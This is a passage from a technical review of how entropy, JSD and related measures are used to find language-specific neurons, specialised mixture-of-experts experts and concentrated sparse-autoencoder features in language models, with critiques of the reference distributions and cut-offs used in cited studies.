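The paper repeated its selection with other ways of comparing two distributions. It measured how well two selections agreed by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

| Measure | Agreement with the overlap selection |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (largest gap between cumulative distributions) | 0.99 |
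| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.92 |
| Energy distance | 0.58 |
| Wasserstein distance (average distance values must move) | 0.47 |

The first three agree with overlap because all four measure how distinguishable two distributions are, and none changes if every activation doubles. The last two grow with the size of the activations, so they favour neurons with large, variable values. The JSD here is between two languages' activation values, not between a distribution and uniform. For this task, the choice of bounded divergence matters far less than using full distributions instead of firing frequencies.

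LAPE's dependence on a zero threshold also causes problems when it is applied at another point in the network. In these models, each neuron's activation is multiplied by a second number before it reaches the next weights. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its firing frequencies are almost uniform across languages. Selecting neurons from the product reduced LAPE's ratio of own-language to other-language damage from 22.8 to 4.5, while the overlap method's ratio fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

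### Learned features and cultures

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applied LAPE to the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. These features are zero or positive, so negative values are no longer a problem, but most are rarely active, which worsens the problem of near-silent units. The authors therefore kept only features active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in some language. They also required that no other language reach half of the highest frequency. This left 540 of about two million features in Llama-3.2-1B.

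The half-of-maximum rule can select features whose activity is spread almost evenly across languages. With the 15 languages used, a feature active on 20% of tokens in one language and 9% in each of the others would satisfy the rule, even though its normalised entropy is 0.99. Even so, suppressing the selected features affected other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did, and counting active features identified the language of a text almost as accurately as fastText, a standard classifier.

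Results for cultures are weaker. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, computed the entropy of each neuron's firing frequencies over texts from six cultures and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then removed any neuron that LAPE had also selected for the culture's language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they describe these as purely cultural. That share depends on the cut-off, because a neuron just outside the lowest 1% for language could still respond mainly to language and yet be counted as purely cultural.

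*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups, all asked in English to reduce the influence of language. The table shows the change in accuracy from switching off a culture's own neurons minus the change from switching off another culture's, in percentage points. More negative numbers mean a more specific effect.

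| Model | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.05 | −4.88 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.38 | −3.61 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | +0.01 | −0.76 |

The margin is the gap between a neuron's highest and second-highest firing frequencies. Unlike entropy, it depends on how often the neuron fires overall. The always-busy neuron in the earlier table has a large margin of 0.45 despite its nearly uniform distribution, while the rare neuron's margin is almost zero.

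Entropy may have done badly partly because of how the study used it. It selected every culture's neurons from the same low-entropy pool, which was at most five times the size of a single culture's selection. With 25 cultures, the average neuron in the pool must belong to at least five of them, which makes culture-specific effects hard to obtain. The margin method avoids this overlap by assigning each neuron to only one culture.

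### Language or script

Even a neuron with a specific effect on Hindi may respond to the Devanagari script rather than the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by converting the same sentences into the Latin alphabet and running LAPE again. LAPE should select similar sets both times if the neurons respond to the language itself, but the Jaccard similarity between the sets was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. The neurons selected for romanised text weren't English neurons either, as their similarity with those selected for English was close to zero.

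Shuffling the words within each sentence, by contrast, left most of the selected neurons unchanged. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity often exceeded 0.7. The neurons therefore seem to respond to characters and words more than to grammar.

Unfamiliarity with romanised text probably doesn't explain the difference. Models with eight and nine billion parameters could translate it reasonably well, and the neurons selected in them still differed between scripts. But automatic romanisation may not match how people type Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters, so the difference could be smaller for natural text.

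Other results fit this account. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated languages that share many characters, and they share many neurons. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mixture of traditional characters and English. Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages in non-Latin scripts had more language-specific neurons and shared few with Latin-script languages. Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of theirs, but they are closely related and use the same alphabet, so either could explain the overlap.

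Differences in script cannot fully explain language-specific neurons. The overlap method found 78 neurons that set Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese apart from the other languages, and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) also cites evidence that models briefly represent words in romanised form in their middle layers before producing another script. This would give different scripts a partly shared representation, and Verma and colleagues found that the neurons for native and romanised text overlapped most in the middle layers, although the similarity there was only about 0.3.

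## Experts in mixture-of-experts models: uniform or base rate as the reference

Studies of mixture-of-experts models often use raw counts of the tokens that each expert receives, whereas studies of language neurons use firing frequencies for each language. With raw counts, an expert can look concentrated on a topic just because the topic is common, so the base rate, which is the average over the whole layer, is often a better reference than uniform.

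### Routing and load balancing

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network of a transformer block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores every expert, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that several of the studies below use, has 64 experts per layer and sends each token to 8.

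Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the cost: rarely used experts learn too little, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks. The standard remedy, load balancing, adds a penalty to the training loss:

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average router probability. If each token goes to one expert and fᵢ = Pᵢ for every expert, the penalty is N Σ fᵢ², which ranges from 1 when all experts are used equally to N when one expert receives every token. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) instead uses the KL divergence from uniform as the penalty. In its experiments, this penalty could make training less likely to succeed, even when the true mixture used all its components equally.

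Uniform is the right reference for load whatever the data contain, because the experts are equally large and an idle one takes up memory without contributing anything.

### Which experts a topic uses, and which topics an expert receives

Equal use of the experts overall does not determine what each expert does. Suppose a layer with four experts processes 900 tokens of prose and 100 tokens of code, and sends each token to one expert.

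| Expert | Prose tokens | Code tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 0 |
| 3 | 250 | 0 |
| 4 | 150 | 100 |

The load is perfectly even. The code column gives the distribution of code over experts, which is as concentrated as possible because expert 4 takes all of it. Expert 4's row gives the distribution of its tokens over topics, which is fairly even, at 60% prose and 40% code. Calling expert 4 a code expert would be misleading because most of its tokens are prose.

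The base rate for how a topic's tokens are spread over experts is the share of all tokens that each expert receives. Successful load balancing makes these shares uniform, so uniform and the base rate are then the same reference. For the mix of topics that an expert receives, the base rate is the mix across all tokens, here 90% prose and 10% code. Load balancing does not change this mix, so the two references still differ.

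The two directions agree on average when the base rate is the reference. The mean KL divergence from the base rate is 0.157 nats here whether we average over the four experts or the two topics, weighting each by its number of tokens. This average is the mutual information between expert and topic, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

A model that is balanced over its training data can still use its experts unevenly on a narrower set of texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, measured routing in three models on exam questions from nine subject areas. The routers divided probability very unequally among experts, with average Gini coefficients between 0.90 and 0.95 (0 means equal shares, and values near 1 mean a few experts get nearly all the probability). But the leading experts were almost the same in every subject, with an average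 Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 between subjects. Every subject therefore looks highly concentrated relative to uniform, but hardly any stands out relative to the base rate.

By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the multiple-choice prompts all end in the same few words, I would expect similar routing whatever the subject, so I would not take that similarity as strong evidence that experts fail to specialise.

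Whether topics can have their own experts also depends on how much text training balances over. In the example, balancing within a small batch that contained only code would spread code across all four experts. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives this as the reason early models that balanced each small batch could not develop topic-specific experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing over the whole training batch instead improved performance and gave experts clearer preferences for particular kinds of text.

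*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual load-balancing penalty and added a reward for JSD between the average routing of different topics. With 49 topic labels, this raised the average score of a 15-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks from 35.59 to 36.65. The gain is modest, but it suggests that balance and specialisation can coexist in practice.

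### Scoring an expert against the base rate

*The Expert Strikes Back* scores an expert by the JSD between its distribution over topics and the base rate of its layer. Scores lie between 0 and 1 because the paper uses base-2 logarithms. To get topics from the model rather than from human categories, the paper groups the vectors that represent the vocabulary at the model's output into 10 to 5,000 clusters. One cluster contains "bee" and "Honey".

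The next table applies both references to the example and adds a random expert, whose tokens have the same mix as the data.

| Expert | JSD from uniform (bits) | JSD from base rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 to 3 (all prose) | 0.311 | 0.052 |
| Expert 4 (60% prose, 40% code) | 0.007 | 0.091 |
| Random expert (90% prose, 10% code) | 0.147 | 0 |

The random expert looks far more specialised than expert 4 when the reference is uniform, but only because prose dominates the data. With the base rate as the reference, the random expert correctly scores zero and expert 4 scores highest.

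However, JSD from the base rate does not measure concentration. Expert 4 scores highest although its mix is the most even of the three. A high score shows that an expert's tokens differ from the layer's usual mix, but one has to look at the expert's own mix to see whether they are concentrated on anything.

The paper computes the base rate as a plain average of the experts' distributions, regardless of how many tokens each expert received. In a balanced layer, this gives the same result as an average weighted by tokens. But if one expert received all 900 prose tokens and another all 100 code tokens, the plain average would be half prose and half code, and both experts would score 0.311. With the weighted average, the prose expert would score 0.052 and the code expert 0.758. Scores under both versions would be useful, since the paper describes routing in its models as unbalanced.

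### The score of a random expert

Like a rarely active neuron, an expert that receives few tokens can score highly by chance. The paper corrects for this by simulating a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the base rate, and subtracting its expected JSD from the real expert's score.

The size of the correction is easy to estimate. Let q be the base rate over k clusters and p the distribution of n random tokens. When the two are close, their JSD is about ⅛ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ nats. The expected value of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n, so the random expert's expected score is about

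(k − 1)/(8n) nats, or 0.18(k − 1)/n bits

provided that most clusters receive many tokens. The paper used a million tokens, which gives an average OLMoE expert 125,000. With 5,000 clusters, a random expert of that size would score only about 0.007. If it received just 5,000 tokens and the clusters were equally common, it would score about 0.24. (The approximation fails there, so this figure comes from the exact distribution of the counts.) With 10 clusters, the same 5,000 tokens would give about 0.0003. Without the correction, rarely used experts would therefore look specialised in very narrow topics.

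Even after subtracting the random score, scores computed with different numbers of clusters are not fully comparable. Splitting clusters into finer ones can never lower the JSD, so almost any expert will score higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. (Small exceptions occur because the paper's fine clusters are not exact subdivisions of its coarse ones.) The score would stay the same only if the expert preferred some broad clusters but followed the usual proportions within each one. Therefore, only the size of the increase is informative.

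### Narrow tasks or mixtures of topics

The paper scores each expert twice, once on the tokens it receives and once on the tokens its output makes more likely. It reports detailed scores for three OLMoE experts.

| Expert's role, as labelled | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX formulas | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
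| Rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives close to the usual mix of tokens but promotes a very narrow set. The name expert receives a selective mix but promotes varied tokens. Across OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and the paper concludes that experts in these layers perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad fields such as biology.

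Increases this large are good evidence that the experts are narrow. They are weaker evidence that the experts specialize in tasks rather than topics, since the game expert could just as well specialize in a small topic. The correction is also probably too small for promoted tokens, because each output promotes several related tokens at once, and these vary more than the same number of independent draws would.

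To test its descriptions of experts, the paper had a language model write new prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. On these prompts, the labelled expert was usually among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time. OLMoE uses only 8 of 64 experts per token, so the router would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time, and nearly all the evidence for the descriptions therefore comes from the matched prompts.

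In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) find experts less coherent. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. A single topic would give one group and random assignment about 16.6, so the experts are more coherent than chance but far from having one topic each.

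The two studies may describe different parts of the same behaviour. *The Expert Strikes Back* derives its labels from the texts where an expert contributes most, so the labels could capture the expert's most distinctive use and miss many weaker ones.

### Comparing languages across layers

Some studies compare the routing of two groups with each other, without a separate reference. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* for sentences in 12 languages and their English translations. In each layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the tokens of each sentence and computed the JSD between the averages for the sentence and its translation.

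The entropy of the routing fell from layer to layer, and plain JSD largely followed this trend. Two distributions that are both spread over most of the experts have to overlap, which limits how far apart they can be. The limit follows from the entropy form of the JSD. With E experts, routing distributions p and q, and midpoint m,

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)] ≤ log E − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

because no distribution over E experts has an entropy above log E. Bandarkar and colleagues divide the JSD by this upper bound. The bound is also the average of the two languages' KL divergences from uniform, so the uniform distribution comes back in as a reference. Rearranging gives

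corrected score = 1 − KL(m, uniform) / ½[KL(p, uniform) + KL(q, uniform)]

The score is the fraction of the two languages' concentration that is lost when we average their distributions over experts. If both languages favour the same experts to the same degree, no concentration is lost and the score is 0.

The correction works well for broad routing but can be too strong for narrow routing. These made-up cases have 128 experts, and each language spreads its routing evenly over the number of experts shown.

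| Experts per language | Experts in common | JSD (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.693 | 2.773 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.347 | 2.773 | 0.125 |

Two languages with no experts in common score 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the third, because JSD cannot exceed log 2, however high the other bound is. Dividing by the smaller of the two bounds would fix this.

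Nearly uniform routing has the opposite problem, because the JSD and the bound both approach zero and tiny differences can produce a high score. Two languages with slight, unrelated preferences score about 0.5, no matter how small those preferences are. High scores in early layers, where entropy is highest, may reflect only small differences in routing. High scores in late layers are more convincing, because lower entropy makes the bound larger.

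After the correction, all 12 languages showed a U-shape in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with high divergence from English in the first and last layers and low divergence in the middle. This suggests that languages share experts mainly in the middle layers. The pattern was less regular in other models. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it clearly only for French and Chinese, and Phi-3.5-MoE showed it only when its first two layers are excluded. Maths and medical text showed a weaker, opposite pattern, diverging most from general text in the middle layers.

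The models did better on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's.

To test whether this sharing matters, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the experts that each model used more for English maths or medical text than for general English text. They made the router favour those experts in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and two tasks. They tuned the method for each model, which may account for some of the gain. But extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy, so the boundaries they drew from the corrected score seem to reflect a real difference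 between layers.

### From concentrated neurons to specialised experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used both references on the same data in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. For each of nine kinds of text, such as code and medical questions, they ranked the neurons inside the experts by contribution to the output and selected the top 1% in each layer. They then counted the selected neurons in each expert.

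The 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held 53% to 84% of them, depending on the model. Under uniform allocation they would hold 10.0% to 10.9%. (The figure is not exactly 10% because, for example, a tenth of 128 experts rounds up to 13.)

Comparing with uniform allocation slightly overstates concentration, because even a random selection would give some experts more neurons than others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1% of a layer is 983 neurons, or an average of 7.7 per expert. I estimate that the top 13 experts would hold about 17% of these neurons if they were selected at random. The measured share was 76.5%, so chance explains very little of the concentration.

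This result shows that the neurons important for a kind of text sit in few experts. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it does not show whether different kinds of text use different experts, because all of them could be relying on the same few busy ones. For that question they switch to a base rate. They keep only neurons selected for a single kind of text and compute

enrichment = (share of the expert's neurons that belong to the kind) / (share of all such neurons in the layer that belong to it)

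If medical neurons make up 30% of an expert's exclusive neurons but 10% of the layer's, the expert's enrichment for medicine is 3. An expert cannot have an enrichment above 1 for every kind of text, so high activity alone does not produce a high value.

When the selection was widened to the top 6.25% of neurons, an average of 13% to 23% of experts, depending on the model, were significantly enriched for a given kind of text. These experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons exclusive to that kind. On new text, their share of the routing was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own kind than for the others. This is fairly good evidence that experts respond more to some kinds of text than to others, but only 28% to 40% of the selected neurons were exclusive, so the same experts also do a lot of work that is shared across kinds.

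### Choosing a reference

The uniform distribution is the right reference for measuring whether a model uses all its experts, or how few experts a topic needs. Claims that an expert specialises in a topic, or that a topic has its own experts, need a base rate as the reference. With small samples, either score also needs a comparison with chance.

A claim that training produced the specialisation also needs an untrained router as a reference. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured the mutual information between experts and three categories of words in a small English–German model. It peaked at 0.115 with the trained router. A router left untrained reached 0.027, about a quarter of that value, probably because words of different categories already had different vectors before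 routing. Shuffling the category labels gave 0.0003 and random routing gave about 0.002, so either of these comparisons alone would suggest that almost all of the effect came from training.

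## Sparse-autoencoder features: several concentration measures on the same data

Experts are part of the model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train afterwards, to split a model's activation vectors into parts that are easier to interpret than neurons. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

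z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible under that restriction. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it then adds to the reconstruction. One autoencoder for the small model Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features, of which about 116 are active at a time.

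As with neurons, the analyst has to choose a set of categories for the distribution. Researchers have used layers, vocabulary tokens and concepts, as well as languages, which were used to find the language-specific features described earlier.

### Activity over layers

Most sparse autoencoders learn from a single layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one autoencoder on the vectors from every layer of a model, so the same feature can appear at any layer. A feature's share of activation at each layer forms a distribution over layers. They computed the normalised entropy of this distribution, which is 0 if the feature is active at only one layer and 1 if it is equally active at every layer.

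Uniform is a good reference here because this autoencoder keeps the same number of features (32 by default) for each token at every layer. Uniform is therefore also the base rate, at least for counts of active features. The distribution, however, uses the size of the activations, which can differ between layers.

Measured over 10 million tokens, the average normalised entropy rose slightly with model size in the Pythia family of language models. For the same model, it was lower when the autoencoder had more features.

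For their main results, Lawson and colleagues use the variance of the layer number instead of entropy. Over the whole dataset, a feature's variance was on average 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. On a single token, it was about 1% to 10% of the feature's own variance over the dataset. A typical feature is therefore active at several layers over many texts, but at close to one layer on any given token. The same effect appeared earlier with attention heads, where rows that were each narrow but concentrated in different places had a broad average.

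A feature could also seem to switch off between layers because the model re-encodes the same information in a different direction. To test this, they translated each layer's vectors into a format closer to the final layer's before training the autoencoder. The overall results stayed the same.

Adding features to the autoencoder lowered the entropy but raised the dataset-wide variance ratio. This is possible because variance depends on the distance between layers, while entropy doesn't depend on their order. Activity split equally between layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25 and an entropy of 0.69, while activity split equally among layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.67 and an entropy of 1.10. Features in larger autoencoders may be active at fewer layers that are farther apart, though the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

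### Influence over vocabulary tokens

A feature's effect on the model's output can also be concentrated. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, measure this from the weights alone. They normalise a feature's decoder vector and multiply it by the matrix that turns vectors into next-token predictions. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is high if the feature makes that token more likely.

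They compare 23 ways of summarising these scores. Some describe the top tokens themselves, such as their length or capitalisation. Others measure concentration, including these three:

- **Entropy**, computed after applying softmax to the top 10, 25, 50 or 100 scores, or to the whole vocabulary.
- **Top-k mass**, the sum of the k highest scores divided by the sum of all positive scores.
- **The Gini coefficient** of the top k scores. With the scores sorted from lowest (s₁) to highest (sₖ), it is 2 Σ i·sᵢ / (k Σ sᵢ) − (k + 1)/k. It is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 − 1/k when one score is positive and the rest are zero.

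Entropy and the Gini coefficient respond to different things, as three made-up sets of scores show.

| Top four scores | Gini coefficient | Softmax entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 0.948 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 0.05 | 0.948 |

The Gini coefficient depends on the ratios between scores and softmax entropy depends on the differences, so one can't substitute for the other. In this data, doubling every score halves the entropy but doesn't change the Gini coefficient, while adding 10 to every score cuts the Gini coefficient to a fifth but doesn't change the entropy.

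Top-k mass on raw scores can miss a peak. Suppose a feature's scores over 256,000 tokens follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except that one token scores 20. Softmax gives that token 99.9% of the weight, but the top-10 mass on the raw scores is only 0.06%, compared with 0.04% without that token, because the denominator includes more than 100,000 small positive scores.

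Many of the 23 scores are nevertheless redundant, and Liu and Deng found clusters of them with high rank correlations. The formulas suggest that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), the ratio of the highest to the lowest score, and the Gini coefficient belong together, because all three depend on ratios. Entropy over the top 50 tokens should also be nearly the same as entropy over the top 100 for most features. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the median top-100 entropy was 0.55, an effective number of 1.7 tokens, so the tokens ranked 51 to 100 have little weight.

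They kept three scores, of which only top-100 entropy measures concentration. The other two measure how similar the top ten tokens are, one by spelling and the other by the model's token vectors. The rank correlations among the three scores, averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-9B, were between 0.53 and 0.69 in absolute value. Features with concentrated influence therefore also tend to promote similar tokens, but the correlations are low enough that each score adds some information.

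### Does low entropy make a feature interpretable?

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it passes a cut-off on all three scores. They set the cut-offs at the median scores in one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then inspected hundreds of features by hand to check that the result matched human judgement. Averaged over the layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 23.3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

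That one-quarter pass rate mostly reflects where the cut-offs are, because half the features in the chosen layer pass each one by definition. If the three scores were independent, 12.5% of features would pass all three cut-offs, and if the scores were identical, 50% would. For bell-shaped scores with correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, I calculate that 26% to 31% would pass. Liu and Deng acknowledge that moving the cut-offs would change the rate. They also present the drop in the pass rate with each added score as evidence that the scores complement one another, but any extra condition would lower the rate, even a random one.

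In Gemma-2-9B, 44% of features passed in layer 5, far fewer in the middle layers, and more again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 60% in the last. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma using the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses separate ones. When they compared Llama's encoder vectors with its input embedding matrix, many features in the early layers did pass.

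That second comparison doesn't normalise the vectors first, and its entropy cut-off is very different. For Gemma-2-9B the cut-off is 4.60496 nats, and the maximum for 100 tokens is 4.60517. A feature at the cut-off has an effective number of tokens of 99.98 out of 100, so half the features in the chosen layer count as concentrated even though nearly all of them are practically uniform. The raw scores are so close together that softmax gives the tokens almost equal probabilities. Softmax also depends on scale, so a longer encoder vector gets a lower entropy even if it favours the same tokens in the same proportions.

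A feature can also be interpretable without having low entropy. One that promoted the names of fifty countries equally would be easy to understand, but its entropy would be log 50, or 3.91, well above the Gemma cut-off of 0.55. The evidence linking low entropy to interpretability is mainly entropy's correlation with the two similarity scores, because the manual inspection covered all three scores together.

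### Top-k mass on attention

Top-k mass is more useful once softmax has turned the scores into weights that sum to one. Liu and Deng use it to find features that direct attention. They treat each feature as a query and every feature in the same autoencoder as a key, then calculate the resulting attention weights in each head of the next layer. A feature is a "query specialist" if its ten largest weights add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. On average across layers, 54% of features qualified in Gemma-2-9B, 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

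These rows are artificial because each feature competes with 16,383 or 32,767 others, while only a few hundred might be active on a real token. So Liu and Deng also tested the specialists on real text. They removed one feature at a time where it was most active and measured the KL divergence between the head's attention rows before and after. The median was between 0.010 and 0.246 nats for specialists, depending on the layer and model, and never above 0.002 for comparison features. The specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs in every layer tested.

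This is strong evidence that the method finds features that affect attention, but it doesn't establish that concentration is the reason. The comparison features had decoder vectors of about the same length, but their query vectors may have differed in length. A longer query vector makes the artificial row sharper and would probably also make removing the feature more disruptive.

One explanation Liu and Deng suggest for Llama's lower rate is that a larger autoencoder may split one feature into two weaker copies, each with lower attention scores. This explanation is incomplete because their derivation leaves out the method's normalisation of each decoder vector, which would restore a weaker copy to full strength.

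### Separation between concepts

Researchers hope that each autoencoder feature will be monosemantic, or respond to a single concept, while ordinary neurons often respond to several. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compare neurons and features with a score based on JSD. For each neuron or feature, they estimate a separate distribution of activation values for each of k concepts, such as news topics. They compute the generalised JSD among the k distributions, divide it by its maximum, log k, and take the square root. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

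On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an autoencoder with 16,384 features and 0.680 for one with 65,536. These differences look smaller than they are because the score is the square root of the JSD as a fraction of its maximum. A single unit with one of these scores would have a JSD of 16%, 39% or 46% of the maximum.

The score compares the concepts' distributions with their own average, as the JSD among attention heads did earlier, rather than with the uniform distribution, and it measures separation, not concentration. A neuron whose activation is always close to 1 on sport, 2 on business and 3 on politics scores 1, because its value always identifies the topic. Yet it fires equally often on all three, so its firing frequencies have the highest possible entropy. A neuron that fires only on sport also scores 1, by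 a special rule for units active on just one concept. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a neuron with clearly separate responses may still count as monosemantic. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to remove one topic from a model's activations, but it is much looser than requiring one neuron per concept.

The special rule also implies that the calculation omits zeros, since otherwise every unit would have a distribution for every concept. The omission matters because autoencoder features are rarely active.

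| Units scored | Share active on an average input | Separability on DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of Gemma-2-2B | nearly all | 0.405 |
| 16,384 features, 285 active | 1.7% | 0.543 |
| 16,384 features, 116 active | 0.7% | 0.621 |
| 65,536 features, 197 active | 0.3% | 0.644 |
| 65,536 features, 93 active | 0.1% | 0.680 |

Separability rises steadily as the units become less active. The paper concludes that sparser features are more specific, and this may be true. But a rarely active feature may also have only a few values for some concepts, and small samples tend to make distributions look more separate than they are, as they did for rarely used experts. The pattern holds in full for only one of the other four datasets, so small samples are unlikely to be the only cause. Shuffling the concept labels and recomputing the scores would show how much small samples contribute.

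The separability score helps predict how well an intervention makes a model fail on one concept while leaving the others intact. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the rest. Across 35 combinations of dataset and model or autoencoder, separability had a correlation of 0.771 with this difference for methods that suppress activations selectively. Some of that correlation comes from the general gap between neurons and autoencoder features. Among the 25 autoencoder results alone, the correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.56.

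### Spread-out changes and concentrated importance

A layer can be very active, or change a lot in training, without mattering much for a task. In the fine-tuning study cited earlier, Li and colleagues measured both change and importance in the same models. To measure change, they took the KL divergence between each attention row before and after fine-tuning and averaged it over all positions and heads in a layer. To measure importance, they compared the signal on each connection between components, such as heads and feed-forward parts, for a normal input and for one with the key words masked. They used gradients to estimate how much the difference affected the model's answer, then added up the estimates for the 400 most important connections, layer by layer.

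Importance had lower entropy over layers than the change in attention did, in every model and task. The layers where attention changed most were often not the most important ones.

But the two entropies aren't quite comparable. The importance distribution leaves out everything below the top 400 connections, so a layer with many moderately important connections could count as zero, whereas the attention distribution includes every head. Dropping the tail tends to lower entropy, and the tail seems to matter here. When Li and colleagues replaced the signals on the top 400 connections with those from the masked input, performance fell by 79% to 86%, but doing the same to 400 random connections still lowered it by 44% to 67%. The ranking does find important connections, but importance is probably less concentrated than an entropy based on the top 400 implies.

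Attention can move between tokens with similar value vectors and leave a head's output almost unchanged, so widespread attention changes do not show that the whole model contributes to the new task. Entropy does not depend on which layers hold the peaks, so matching entropies do not show that change and importance occur in the same layers. Testing that requires comparing the distributions of change and importance layer by layer.

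## Whole activation vectors: what random numbers would score

Entropy reaches its maximum, log n, when all n neurons in a layer are equally active. A layer of random activations would score below log n because random numbers differ in size, so a score below log n does not by itself show that a layer concentrates its activity. How far below log n random activations would score depends on how the analyst turns activations into a distribution.

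### The entropy of random activations

Suppose a layer's n activations are independent draws from one distribution, and the analyst converts each to a weight that is zero or positive. Let r be a weight divided by the average weight. In a large layer each neuron's share is about r/n, which gives

H ≈ log n − E[r log r]

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The gap below log n therefore depends on the shape of the distribution but not on the number of neurons. For Gaussian (bell-curve) activations x with mean 0 and variance 1, it works out as follows.

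- Absolute values: the average of |x| is √(2/π), and the average of |x| log |x| is √(2/π) × ½(log 2 − γ), where γ = 0.577 is Euler's constant. The gap is ½(log 2 − γ) − log √(2/π) = ½(log π − γ) = 0.284 nats.
- Squares: r is x² itself, and the average of x² log x² is 2 − log 2 − γ = 0.730 nats.
- Softmax of scores with standard deviation s, as in an attention row: log r is the score minus s²/2. Weighting by r moves the average score from 0 to s², so the gap is s² − s²/2 = s²/2.

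The table also includes activations after ReLU, which sets about half of them to zero and so halves the effective number. The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is Brzezinka's formula.

| Random activations | Gap below log n (nats) | Effective number | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, absolute values | 0.284 | 0.75n | 0.64n |
| Gaussian, squares | 0.730 | 0.48n | 0.33n |
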